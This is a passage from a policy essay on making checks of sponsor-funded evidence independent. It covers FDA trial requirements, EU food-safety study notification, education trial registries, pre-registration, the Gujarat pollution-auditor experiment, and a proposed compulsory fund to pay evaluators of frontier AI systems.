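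Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients, compares the revised draft with the 2019 one. In 2019 the FDA said that two trials would be more convincing than one, but it now says only that several trials "can help provide strong evidence". The firm says the revision largely describes what the agency already did. The agency took comments until 22 September 2026, and the draft does not bind it. Makary and Prasad had both left their posts by July, when the firm wrote the note.

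Janet Woodcock, who led the FDA's drug centre for more than 20 years, told The Independent that the change makes sense and will mostly affect drugs for common diseases, because cancer and rare-disease drugs were already approved on the basis of one trial. The objections are also strongest for common diseases, because they have enough patients for a second trial and a useless drug would reach far more people. Deva Puranam, a former quality official at the drug company Viatris, argued in European Pharmaceutical Review that relying on one trial could let outlier results pass as breakthroughs. As an alternative to two trials, Puranam suggested one larger and more diverse trial, or follow-up studies that regulators actually enforce.

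The old two-trial rule did not require a separate team, however. The same company could design both trials, hire the same contractor to run them and analyse both sets of data. The FDA's move to one trial weakens protection against chance results unless the agency tightens its threshold. It removes little protection against a slanted design, because two trials by one sponsor offered little to begin with.

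### Food safety in the European Union

Pesticide makers usually pay for a single set of safety studies, and several governments may rely on it under the OECD's mutual acceptance of data system. In 2017 more than a million Europeans signed a petition against glyphosate that also asked for public authorities, instead of industry, to commission the studies used to approve pesticides.

The EU went part of the way with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381* (2019), which has applied since March 2021. It covers pesticides, food additives, genetically modified crops and other products whose evidence goes to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the agency that assesses food risks. Its main new duties and powers are these:

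- A company must notify EFSA of a study before it starts, giving the title, the scope, the laboratory and the planned dates. The laboratory has to notify it too.
- If an application contains a study that the company failed to notify, or omits one that it did notify, the authorities will not accept the application without a valid justification. The company can try again, but the check on whether the new application is admissible starts only six months later.
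- The public can comment on applications and point EFSA to other evidence.
- In exceptional cases of serious controversy or conflicting results, the European Commission may ask EFSA to commission studies that verify the evidence, at public expense.

Advance notification makes it harder for a company to run ten studies and submit only two. EFSA can compare its list of notified studies with the application and see what is missing. To hide a study, the company would need the laboratory to break the rules too. Notification is weaker than full pre-registration, because giving a study's title and scope doesn't commit the company to a particular outcome or statistical analysis.

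Verification studies are closer to a real replication, because the company doesn't control the funding or the design. The regulation lets the new study go beyond the evidence in dispute, so EFSA could commission a more sensitive test instead of repeating a poor one. But only the Commission can ask for such a study, and the words "exceptional" and "serious" set a high bar.

It is unclear how often the Commission has used this power. According to *Information on Commission's evaluation of EFSA's performance (2017-2024)* (2024), from DG SANTE, the Commission's health and food department, the Commission had to evaluate EFSA's performance by 28 March 2026 and must do so every five years afterwards. These evaluations are an obvious place to report the number of verification studies and how often companies failed to notify their own studies.

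### What the registries of programmes require

Ministries and schools often choose social programmes from registries, which are lists that grade programmes by the strength of their evidence. Registries differ considerably in their rules on replication and independence.

Blueprints for Healthy Youth Development, run from the University of Colorado, gives programmes one of three grades. A "promising" programme needs one good randomised trial or two good studies without random allocation. A "model" programme needs two randomised trials, or one trial and one good study without random allocation, and an effect that lasts at least a year after the programme ends. For "model plus", at least one good study with positive results must come from researchers outside the developer's team who have no financial interest in the programme. Those researchers must have collected and analysed the data and written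 the study.

Under these rules, a developer can reach the "model" grade with two trials of its own. Such trials are the shared-design cases in the table, so a ministry learns more from the step up to "model plus" than from the developer's second trial.

The What Works Clearinghouse, the American education database, has never asked for independence in this way, even though developers' own studies in it show larger effects. It judges mainly whether a study's design can support a claim about cause. Its old top rating required at least two studies with significant benefits, but it now grades the pooled result of whatever studies qualify. For federal grants, a single trial can count as strong evidence if it covers several sites and at least 350 students. In February 2025 the Education Department cancelled many research contracts, including work for the Clearinghouse. Its ratings still help identify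 sound studies, but a ministry has to look up separately who ran them.

### The Education Endowment Foundation

The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), the English charity that paid for the two trials of Philosophy for Children, routinely separates developers from evaluators. The government gave it £125 million in 2011 to find out what helps poorer pupils. By 2019 the EEF had commissioned more than 191 trials, according to the University of York (2019).

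A typical EEF trial begins when a developer, such as a charity with a reading scheme, applies for a grant. The EEF pays for the scheme to run in schools and appoints an evaluator from a panel of universities and research organisations. The evaluator, the developer and the EEF agree the design, and the EEF publishes the protocol before the results are known. The evaluator assigns schools or pupils at random, collects or obtains the test scores, and writes the report. The EEF publishes the report whatever the result, with a rating from zero to five padlocks for how secure the finding is. The data then go into an archive, where other researchers can apply to reanalyse them.

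An EEF trial addresses most of the faults that the earlier checks missed. The developer can't withhold a bad result, switch the main outcome unnoticed or mark its own pupils' tests. It still has a say in the design and usually trains the teachers, so the trial can overstate the effect of a programme that depends on its developer's attention. The EEF tests for this with larger trials under everyday conditions.

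*Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) reviewed 141 trials, involving 1,222,024 pupils, commissioned by the EEF and its American counterpart, a government evaluation centre. The average effect was only 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 52nd percentile. The confidence intervals were 0.30 standard deviations wide on average. An interval of that width around the average effect runs from about −0.09 to 0.21, which includes both mild harm and a benefit ministries would welcome.

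Lortie-Forgues told Tes that only 23 percent of the EEF trials gave a statistically significant result (*RCTs in education 'uninformative' and 'expensive'*, 2019). He added in a comment on Schools Week that 55 percent left it unclear whether to expand a programme or drop it. Across all 141 trials, the median Bayes factor, which measures how far the data favour a real effect over none, was 0.56. A ministry that thought a programme had a 50 percent chance of working would lower its estimate only to 36 percent after a trial with that result.

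Replication doesn't help much if each trial is this imprecise. If a programme's true effect is 0.06 and the interval has the average width, a trial has only about a 12 percent chance of detecting the benefit. Two such trials would both detect it only about 1 time in 70. A registry that required two positive trials would reject almost every programme of this kind, including those that work. A trial would have to be about 13 times as large to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the benefit.

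Lortie-Forgues and Inglis suggest several reasons for the weak results. The research behind a programme may be unreliable, the programme may not be ready for a trial, teachers may not have learned to use it properly, or the trial itself may be poorly designed. So small average effects do not prove that independent evaluation removes the bias of earlier studies, although that is probably part of the explanation. Pooling the results of several trials of the same programme would make better use of the money than counting how many were statistically significant.

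### Pre-registration and the heart trials

Pre-registration complements replication because it lets readers see how many trials a sponsor started. The best-known evidence that it changes results is *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the American government's heart institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 percent) published from 2000 onwards.

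Researchers had registered all the later trials in the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, but none of the earlier ones. In 12 of the 25 later trials, some other heart-related outcome improved significantly. Kaplan and Irvin argue that nearly half of the later trials might have reported success if researchers had not declared a main outcome in advance. They also checked other explanations. Companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the later trials, so a lack of industry involvement can't explain the poor results. Researchers used placebos about as often in both periods (60 and 64 percent), so stronger comparison treatments can't explain them either.

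This pattern is consistent with registration having stopped researchers from choosing outcomes after seeing the results, but it does not prove it. Every early trial was unregistered and every later one registered, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have produced the same contrast. Heart patients had better routine treatment by then, which left less for a new drug to improve. The treatments being tested also changed, and several of the later trials were of vitamins or hormones, which turned out not to prevent heart disease.

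The early trials were also more likely to measure something intermediate, such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery. Sixteen of the 30 early trials did so, compared with only four of the 25 later ones. Drugs can change such measures more easily than they can prevent heart attacks. This doesn't explain the whole drop, though, because among trials that counted deaths, strokes or other illness, the share with a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

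Timing is a bigger problem for the registration theory. ClinicalTrials.gov opened to the public in 2000, and 18 of the 25 later trials had received funding before then. Their teams registered them before publishing, but cannot have made that public commitment before starting. Registration may still have discouraged them from switching outcomes at the last minute.

Deaths from any cause offer another test, because nobody can redefine them. Five of 24 early trials reduced such deaths, compared with at most one of the 25 later trials. Registration is very unlikely to have caused that decline, so if the decline was real, something else must have made success rarer. With numbers this small, it may have been chance.

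Some psychology journals offer registered reports. Before anyone collects data, reviewers judge the question and method, and the journal promises to publish the study. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that the first hypothesis held up in 44 percent of registered reports and 96 percent of ordinary articles. The studies date from the same years, so a change over time can't explain the gap. Researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt, however, and many registered reports were replications of earlier work. Even so, the gap is so large that selection of positive results in ordinary articles probably accounts for much of it.

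A public plan only helps if somebody compares it with the article, and most registrations are too vague for a full check, as the *Anaesthesia* trials showed. A public plan also doesn't improve a bad design, since a painkiller maker can register an unfair comparison a year in advance and then follow the plan exactly.

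## Who chooses and pays the checker

Whether a checker objects to an unfair comparison depends partly on who hired them. In most markets for checking, the party being checked chooses and pays the checker, and it would rather have one who finds nothing wrong. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that took the choice of auditor away from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

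### Why a hired checker tends to be lenient

A company that hires its checker can also drop them. Suppose a pollution auditor has 30 clients, each worth one unit of profit a year, and clients normally stay for three more years. If the auditor honestly reports that a client is breaking the law, that client leaves and the auditor loses three units. If the auditor writes a false report instead, it loses nothing unless somebody finds out, in which case it loses its licence and all 30 clients, worth 90 units. So a false report is more profitable than an honest one if the chance of discovery is below 3 in 90, or about 3 percent.

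The usual defence of letting sponsors choose and pay their checkers is that a checker with more clients has more to lose if a false report is exposed. An auditor with 300 clients should stay honest even if only one false report in 200 comes to light. But this works only if someone is looking for false reports. It also assumes the firm acts as one person, although the partner who signs the report may depend on a single client.

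A client can get a lenient verdict even from honest checkers by shopping around. Suppose each of five checkers has an even chance of rejecting a borderline product. If their judgements are independent, there is a 97 percent chance (1 − 0.5⁵) that at least one would accept it.

The checker may also sell the client other services, such as tax advice, and a strict report then puts those contracts at risk too. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron until Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in late 2001. The year before, Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. The total was less than 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but a large sum for the Houston office that did the audit.

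Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, had asked for a rule requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress left it out. Companies still hire and pay their own auditors, although a committee of the board of directors, rather than management, now chooses them.

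Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay, had the same problem. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid them to rate securities built from home loans. A bank that could not get the top grade, AAA, from one agency would go to another (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). Moody's, one of the three big agencies, later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, according to the US commission that investigated the crisis.

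House prices fell further than most people expected, so the downgrades do not prove that money swayed the agencies. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that offer stronger evidence. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. All this happened in a market dominated by three firms, each with a reputation to protect.

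### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat's audit system began with a lawsuit that farmers brought in 1995 over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. The state's High Court ordered highly polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and the chimney, and reports to the factory and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

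The court had foreseen conflicts of interest, so auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification over an inaccurate report. But the factory still chose and paid them. Factories reported paying 24,000 rupees on average (about $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost around 40,000. At the price factories paid, many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. The regulator assumed the reports were unreliable and gave them only a cursory look.

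In 2009 the researchers and the regulator divided 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat at random into two groups. The 240 factories in the control group went on hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the team made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that one.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
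- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges did not themselves audit this class of factory. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

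Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of control factories without warning the auditors. This gave the researchers two readings of the same pollutants at the same factories, in both groups.

| Measure | Factory hires its auditor | Auditor assigned and back-checked |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
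| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings within the limit in audits, compared with back-checks (all pollutants) | 29 points | 5 points |

"Just below" here means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported 93 percent of particulate readings as within the limit, but 59 percent of the back-checks exceeded it. The cluster of readings just below the limit resembles the surplus of p-values just below 0.05 in the *Anaesthesia* trials. Auditors also missed some very clean factories, probably because writing down a plausible number was cheaper than measuring.

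Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the drop, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at factories assigned to them than at factories that had hired them.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers arranged a separate survey of the factories' pollution. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with assigned auditors (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL, the research network that Duflo co-founded, puts the fall at 28 percent in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* and describes it as covering air and water pollutants. But the drop came from water pollutants, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. Part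 of the gap also comes from a few extremely dirty control factories. It shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers cap the highest readings, though they give good reasons for thinking those readings were real.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. This fits the regulator's pattern of punishment, in which factories at more than ten times the limit received a closure warning or lost their electricity in over 70 percent of cases, and factories less than 50 percent over it in fewer than 10 percent. Honest reports made factories cleaner only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

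### What the experiment cannot separate

Every factory in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment, central payment, back-checks and pay for accuracy each contributed. The sample was too small to test each change separately.

There is weaker evidence on two of them, accuracy pay and back-checks. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution at the assigned factories rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group, although something else could have changed then. Auditors also seem to have reported more accurately at control factories after a surprise back-check there.

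Duflo and colleagues make a plausible but only theoretical argument that higher pay, back-checks and assigning auditors to factories depend on one another. If pay rises without back-checks, the auditor can keep the money or share it with the factory. If back-checks come without assignment, auditors can still win clients by being known as lenient. Assignment alone fails if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring.

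In the 30-client example, either assignment or back-checks could be enough on its own to keep the auditor honest. Assignment removes the auditor's three-unit loss from reporting honestly, and checking a fifth of readings makes discovery about six times as likely as it needs to be. But a factory facing closure can offer a bribe of far more than three units, and then the auditor also needs a strong reason to fear discovery.

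Duflo and her colleagues helped design the reform they tested, so they were in effect evaluating their own work. Randomisation and the colleges' repeat readings make a biased result much less likely, but a second trial by another team would still be useful. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

Gujarat's regulator approved the changes in 2012, but they needed the High Court's agreement and took effect only in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice, and factories pay a fixed fee. The new guidelines also required a second check of auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, reported in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation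 in India* (2019) that on-site back-checks were still not in place four years later. Officials scrutinised the audit reports instead. 3ie suspects the reason was a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors.

Gujarat is therefore running a version of the system that the experiment never tested. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the reform but made no changes, and factories there certify their own compliance.

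### Five arrangements compared

Other institutions separate the payer from the checker to different degrees. Kalkar and colleagues describe how several of them raise their money.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who selects the checker | Who controls publication | Who checks the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB (US company audits) | Public companies and brokers, through a compulsory fee | The company hires its auditor, and the PCAOB picks which audits to inspect | The PCAOB, but it withholds some criticism if the audit firm fixes the problem within a year | The PCAOB checks auditors, and the SEC oversees the PCAOB |
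| Skilled-person reviews (UK financial firms) | The firm under review | The regulator or the firm | The regulator, which usually keeps the report private | The regulator |
| Health Effects Institute (air pollution research) | The EPA and the motor industry, jointly | The institute | The institute | A review committee separate from the one that oversees the research |
| FDA user fees (US drug reviews) | Drug makers | FDA staff review the trials, but the company picks who runs them | The FDA, for its own reviews | Congress, which renews the fees every five years |
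| Meta Oversight Board (decisions on posts) | Meta, through a trust | Meta chose the first chairs, who helped to choose the other members | The Board | No outside body |

The PCAOB checks a sample of auditors' work, which is the half of the Gujarat package that Gujarat did not keep, but the company still chooses the auditor. An inspector who reads audit files also learns less than a college that takes a new water sample, because an auditor can make up a consistent file.

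In Britain the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, can order an expert review of a firm and make the firm pay for it. If the regulator also picks the reviewer, the firm has little influence over them. The weakness of this arrangement is that the regulator may not publish the full report. In 2018 a parliamentary committee published one such report, on how the bank RBS had treated struggling business customers, because the regulator would not release it in full.

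The Health Effects Institute, which organised the reanalysis of the Six Cities air-pollution study, takes money from two sides that often disagree about pollution rules. This gives both sides a reason to accept its results, but the institute needs both to keep paying.

Since 1992, drug makers have had to pay user fees towards the FDA's review of their applications. A company owes the fee whatever the FDA decides, so it cannot punish a refusal by withholding payment. The industry as a whole has more influence, because the FDA negotiates review deadlines and other commitments with it before each renewal of the fee program.

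Meta set up its Oversight Board to hear appeals over posts it had removed or left up. It put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the Board's first six years. The trust holds the members' contracts, and its trustees must consent before a contract ends early. This protects members from dismissal over one unwelcome decision. In the longer term, they still depend on Meta, which adds money to the trust when it chooses to.

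Voluntary pools have done worse. At the National Academies workshop, Sunita Sah of Cornell University described a hospital that let companies pay into a central research fund that its doctors could apply to. After awarding the money, the hospital revealed which company it had come from, and the doctor had to write a thank-you note. Lisa Bero had worked at two institutions that tried pooling, and at both the companies withdrew their money, presumably because they no longer got credit or influence for it. If companies can leave a pool, those that stay will mostly be the ones that expect good results.

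Disclosure is cheaper than a pool, but Sah's research suggests it is a poor substitute. To use a disclosure, readers have to know how much the payment biased the result, and they usually don't. In her studies, some people ignored the disclosure and others discounted the advice inconsistently. Disclosure can even make advisers feel they have dealt with the problem. It works best when having to disclose leads people to refuse the money.

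### A fund for AI evaluators

Frontier AI companies mostly choose and pay their own outside evaluators. In November 2026 Kalkar and colleagues proposed a compulsory fund instead. They write about independent verification organisations, which a state would license to assess AI systems against set criteria. Several American states have begun to create these bodies. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that evaluate AI and could receive money from such a fund, which is a reason to examine the proposal closely but not to dismiss it.

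One proposal would split the job of choosing and paying evaluators between two bodies. An oversight body would decide which evaluators qualify and review their work. A fund administrator, housed inside the oversight body but governed separately, would collect the money, assign the evaluators and pay them. Neither AI companies nor evaluators would have a say in running the fund.

An evaluation would go roughly as follows:

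1. A law makes AI companies pay in advance, on a sliding scale that reflects the expected work.
2. When a system needs an evaluation, licensed evaluators submit plans that state the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they will need.
3. A committee with fixed terms rules out plans that are technically weak or insecure, and only then compares prices. If several evaluators qualify, it picks one by rotation or competition.
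4. The company may object that the evaluator has a documented conflict of interest or lacks the qualifications, but it may not choose another.
5. The administrator pays as the evaluator completes agreed stages of work. The evaluator earns nothing extra for a favourable result, or for finding more failures.
6. The company and the oversight body receive the full report, and the public gets a shorter statement of the result and its limits.

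The administrator never sees the findings, so it cannot reward evaluators for them. Part of the money goes into a reserve for repeat tests and disputed results, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator can block its use.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for standard contract terms that stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and for a body like the PCAOB to audit the auditors. It also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies. Kalkar and colleagues propose one in detail, but nobody has tried it on AI.

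### Cost, scarce evaluators and capture

The money is probably the easiest part. Suppose five companies each release a major model every two months, about the pace Kalkar and colleagues report for leading laboratories, and each evaluation costs $2 million (an invented figure). Thirty evaluations would cost $60 million a year, and repeating a fifth of them, as in Gujarat, would add $12 million. The largest AI companies could afford this. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the Gujarat reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive.

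The cost grows quickly if the fund also covers companies that use AI tools built by others, as the proposal eventually intends. To limit the cost, whether a tool needs an evaluation would depend on how it is used. The same model might need one when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. Somebody would still have to make that judgement for a very large number of tools.

Delay could be a worse problem than cost. With a new model every two months, a tender for each evaluation could use up much of the time available for testing. Choosing evaluators by lottery from a standing list of approved ones would be quicker. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year in complex settings, where a checker needs time to learn a client's books. An AI evaluator could serve a single non-renewable term of, say, three years at one company.

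Random assignment needs enough checkers to choose from. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were active in the first year, and more wanted to join the new system than it could use. AI has far fewer, and Kalkar and colleagues cite research finding that the pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with the staff of the frontier companies and the evaluators they already contract. Suppose six organisations can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. If two have worked for the company and one is fully booked, only three are left to draw from. The company can guess which will be chosen, and all three will want to stay on good terms with a possible future employer or client.

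Two of the proposal's safeguards would make this shortage worse. It would license evaluators only for particular kinds of work, which is sensible but divides a small group into smaller ones. It would also bar them from selling advice to the companies they evaluate, which removes income that small organisations rely on. The proposal sets aside money for training and new entrants, and would let specialists work together under one lead organisation, but these measures will take years to produce many more evaluators. Until then, a government could start with the few tests that the largest number of organisations can run competently, instead of trying to cover every system that might need testing.

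The fund could also be captured, meaning that the people it is supposed to oversee gain control of it. A compulsory fee stops a company from withdrawing, but the company can still lobby the legislature over the fund's budget. Established evaluators could also shape the rules to keep newcomers out. Separating the money does not address another risk that Kalkar and colleagues describe, which is that evaluators and company staff often know each other and think alike about which dangers matter.

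The proposal's safeguards are much like those around the PCAOB. A publicly accountable body would approve the fund's budget and fees, an outside auditor would examine its accounts every year, and committee members would have to declare their interests. But the committee would still use a lot of judgement in picking evaluators, which leaves it open to lobbying. In Gujarat, software makes the assignments, so there is nobody to lobby. The committee could decide which evaluators are competent and then choose among them by lottery.

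The checks on evaluators also need strengthening. The oversight body would review a partly random sample of evaluations, but the reserve would pay for repeat tests only when documented risks or evidence called for them, so an evaluator who writes plausible reports would rarely face one. In Gujarat, random back-checks included new readings. A fund could likewise have a second team rerun a random share of the tests, which is often quicker for an AI system than for a factory. Reruns would not settle matters of judgement, such as how much danger a given score indicates.

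Honest findings would also achieve little if no authority acted on them. Under the proposal, evaluators supply evidence, and regulators, courts, insurers and buyers decide what to do about it. Gujarat's dirtiest factories reduced their pollution because the regulator could cut off their electricity, while the moderately dirty ones, which had little to fear, carried on much as before.

A government that set up such a fund could test it much as Gujarat did. The fund would assign the evaluator for a random half of new models, and companies would hire their own for the rest. A separate team would then rerun a sample of the tests from both groups without knowing who had chosen the evaluator. With 30 models a year the results would be rough, but a gap as large as Gujarat's would probably be detectable within two years.

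## Which studies should be checked, and how thoroughly

Even if a compulsory fund paid for every check, somebody would still have to decide which studies get one, because auditing or repeating all of them would take too long. People who want checks to be compulsory usually rely on four claims:

1. Sponsors influence the results of the studies they pay for.
2. The people who use those studies can't see the influence.
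3. Checks find it.
4. The mistakes that checks prevent cost more than the checks.

### How well the four claims hold up

Sponsors certainly slant some results, but part of the funding effect may come from companies picking better products to test. The effect therefore justifies checking sponsored studies more often than others, but not assuming that any particular one is wrong.

People who use research often can't see industry's influence on it. Lauber, McGee and Gilmore (2021), in *Commercial use of evidence in public health policy*, examined 26 submissions by food-industry associations to World Health Organization consultations from 2016 to 2018. The associations cited 39 identifiable sources to support their claims about regulation, such as that taxes on sugary drinks don't work. Two-thirds of these sources had industry funding or links, and more than half of the academic articles among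 them declared no conflict of interest. The researchers found many of the links only by searching the web for authors' names alongside those of food companies, which a busy official is unlikely to do.

Other problems are easy to see. Anyone who reads a trial report can notice that the sponsor compared its drug only with a placebo. Six of the associations' claims cited independent, peer-reviewed research, but none of the six represented it properly. An official could have discovered that by reading the cited articles.

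Whether checks find a sponsor's influence depends on which checks are chosen. In the cancer trial described earlier, comparing every entry with the hospital charts left the main result unchanged, while Gujarat's reform cut false reports by about 80 percent. There are few good figures on how many faults an audit or reanalysis catches, so any calculation of a check's value has to assume a figure.

Whether the harm from mistakes outweighs the effort of checking varies from study to study. Two simple models help with this comparison, one of the sponsor deciding whether to run a trial and one of the ministry deciding whether to trust it.

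### When it pays to test a useless product

Suppose a company knows that its drug is useless. A trial costs C, the drug has a probability α of passing by luck, and approval is worth a profit of R. On average the company gains αR − C, so it pays to run the trial if

α > C / R

If a trial costs $50 million and a drug that passes earns $1 billion before trial costs, a company that cares only about profit can expect to make money by testing useless drugs when more than 5 percent of them pass.

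*Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014) derives a rule for a regulator that doesn't know how many of the products it might receive are bad. The safe policy is to set α, the significance threshold, just low enough that nobody gains by testing a product they know is useless. Tetenov thinks the supply of bad ideas is nearly unlimited. Anyone could come up with thousands of school reforms, for example, and a few would pass a trial by luck. The rule also explains why regulators cap the rate of false positives first and only then try to avoid missing good products, which is otherwise hard to justify.

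*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) applies the same reasoning to simplified versions of the FDA's rules. The table uses the paper's probabilities for three of the rules and adds a single ordinary trial at half the cost.

| What the regulator requires | Cost of the trials | Chance that a useless drug passes | Profit above which testing it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
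| Two trials, both significant | $50 million | 0.0625% | $80 billion |
| One trial with a stricter threshold | $50 million | 0.5% | $10 billion |
| One ordinary trial | $25 million | 2.5% | $1 billion |
| Two trials, at least one significant | $50 million | 4.94% | $1 billion |

Under the old two-trial rule, only a company expecting one of the most profitable drugs in history would have gained by testing a placebo. With a single ordinary trial, the profit threshold falls to $1 billion, which many drugs reach. Under its new default, the FDA also asks for confirmatory evidence alongside the single trial, so the threshold is higher, but the comparison is a good argument for the stricter significance level that the FDA suggests in its draft guidance for some single trials.

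The change can be abrupt. In another of Bates and colleagues' examples, a trial costs $10 million and useless drugs pass 5 percent of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, companies with useless drugs don't apply. If it is worth $1 billion, they all apply, and if there are 20 useless drugs for every good one, 56 percent of the approved drugs are useless, even though the statistical test is the same.

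Sponsor influence makes the problem worse. In the parenting-course example, where influence turned 20 percent of negative results positive, useless courses passed 24 percent of the time. At that rate, a $50 million trial of a useless product breaks even on average once approval is worth $208 million. If an outside check catches 70 percent of the manipulated positives, the pass rate falls to 10.7 percent and the break-even value rises to $467 million. The check deters some trials of useless products, but the break-even value is still well below the $1 billion it would be without sponsor influence.

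As Bates and colleagues acknowledge, a real company seldom knows that its drug is useless. Suppose it thinks the drug has a 10 percent chance of working, and that working drugs pass 80 percent of the time and useless ones 5 percent. The drug's chance of passing is then 12.5 percent, and a $50 million trial is profitable on average if approval is worth more than $400 million. Companies will therefore test unlikely drugs much more readily than the model suggests. But the model also ignores deterrents such as lawsuits, damaged reputations and insurers who won't pay much for a drug with weak evidence. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, estimated that a false-positive rate of about 15 percent would be low enough to deter companies from putting useless drugs through an average late-stage trial. Bates and colleagues are stricter because they consider cheap trials of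 unusually profitable drugs, which are the ones a company would choose if it knew its drug was useless.

*The number of outcomes a sponsor tests* also matters. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, by Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, shows that the regulator should demand stronger evidence for each claim if testing more claims costs the sponsor nothing extra. If each additional claim costs as much as the last, no correction is needed. A trial that measures 20 outcomes on the same patients is much closer to the first case, and so is an AI benchmark, which a company can rerun for very little. If a run costs $10,000 and a good score wins a $10 million contract, the model's limit on false positives is 0.1 percent. The cost of the test deters almost nobody in that situation, so independent checking matters more.

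### Strict rules also keep out good products

*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) extends the model to count the useful products that sponsors never bring forward, and to let sponsors choose the size of their trials. A stricter threshold discourages sponsors from bringing forward useless products, but also useful ones with small markets, such as drugs for rare diseases. In this model, the customary 0.05 threshold fits the median revenues of three major categories of drugs reasonably well.

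Compulsory checks can also keep useful drugs off the market if the sponsor has to pay for them. If a working drug has an 80 percent chance of passing a $50 million trial, the trial is worth running only if approval would bring in at least $62.5 million. A compulsory $20 million check raises that minimum to $87.5 million. Working drugs that would bring in an amount between those two figures would never reach patients, so it makes sense for the public to pay for checking them.

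Bates and colleagues propose replacing the pass mark with a limit on profit that rises with the evidence. Before the trial, the company chooses a scoring rule whose score must average no more than 1 if the product is useless (statisticians call this score an e-value). The company may then earn at most the cost of its trial multiplied by its score. A company that spent $50 million could choose a 5 percent test with a profit cap of $1 billion, or a 0.5 percent test with a cap of $10 billion. With either test, a useless drug earns back at most its trial costs on average.

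The FDA has no power over drug profits, so this proposal is a long way from becoming law. A ministry that buys a parenting course could do this more easily because it sets the size of the contract. It could buy the course for a few districts after one positive trial and for the whole country after a second.

### What a check is worth to the buyer

In the earlier example, the developers' influence meant that, after a positive result, the ministry put the probability that a course worked at 0.60 instead of 0.87. Of the 420 positive results, 252 were for working courses, and influence produced 12 of these. The other 168 were for useless courses, and influence produced 133 of them.

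A check that catches 70 percent of the manipulated results removes about 8 working courses and 93 useless ones, leaving about 244 working courses and 75 useless ones. A course that passes the check therefore has a 0.76 probability of working.

Now suppose that adopting a working course is worth +100 to the public and adopting a useless one is worth −200, because it uses up money and displaces something better. Adopting every course with a positive result gives

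0.60 × 100 − 0.40 × 200 = −20

If the ministry checks first and adopts only the courses that pass (about 76 percent), it gains about 22 per positive result before subtracting the cost of the check.

The check is worth 42, the difference between the two, only to a ministry that would otherwise have believed the developers. A ministry that knew about the influence would refuse the unchecked course and get zero, so for that ministry the check is worth 22.

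The value of the check depends heavily on how common the influence is:

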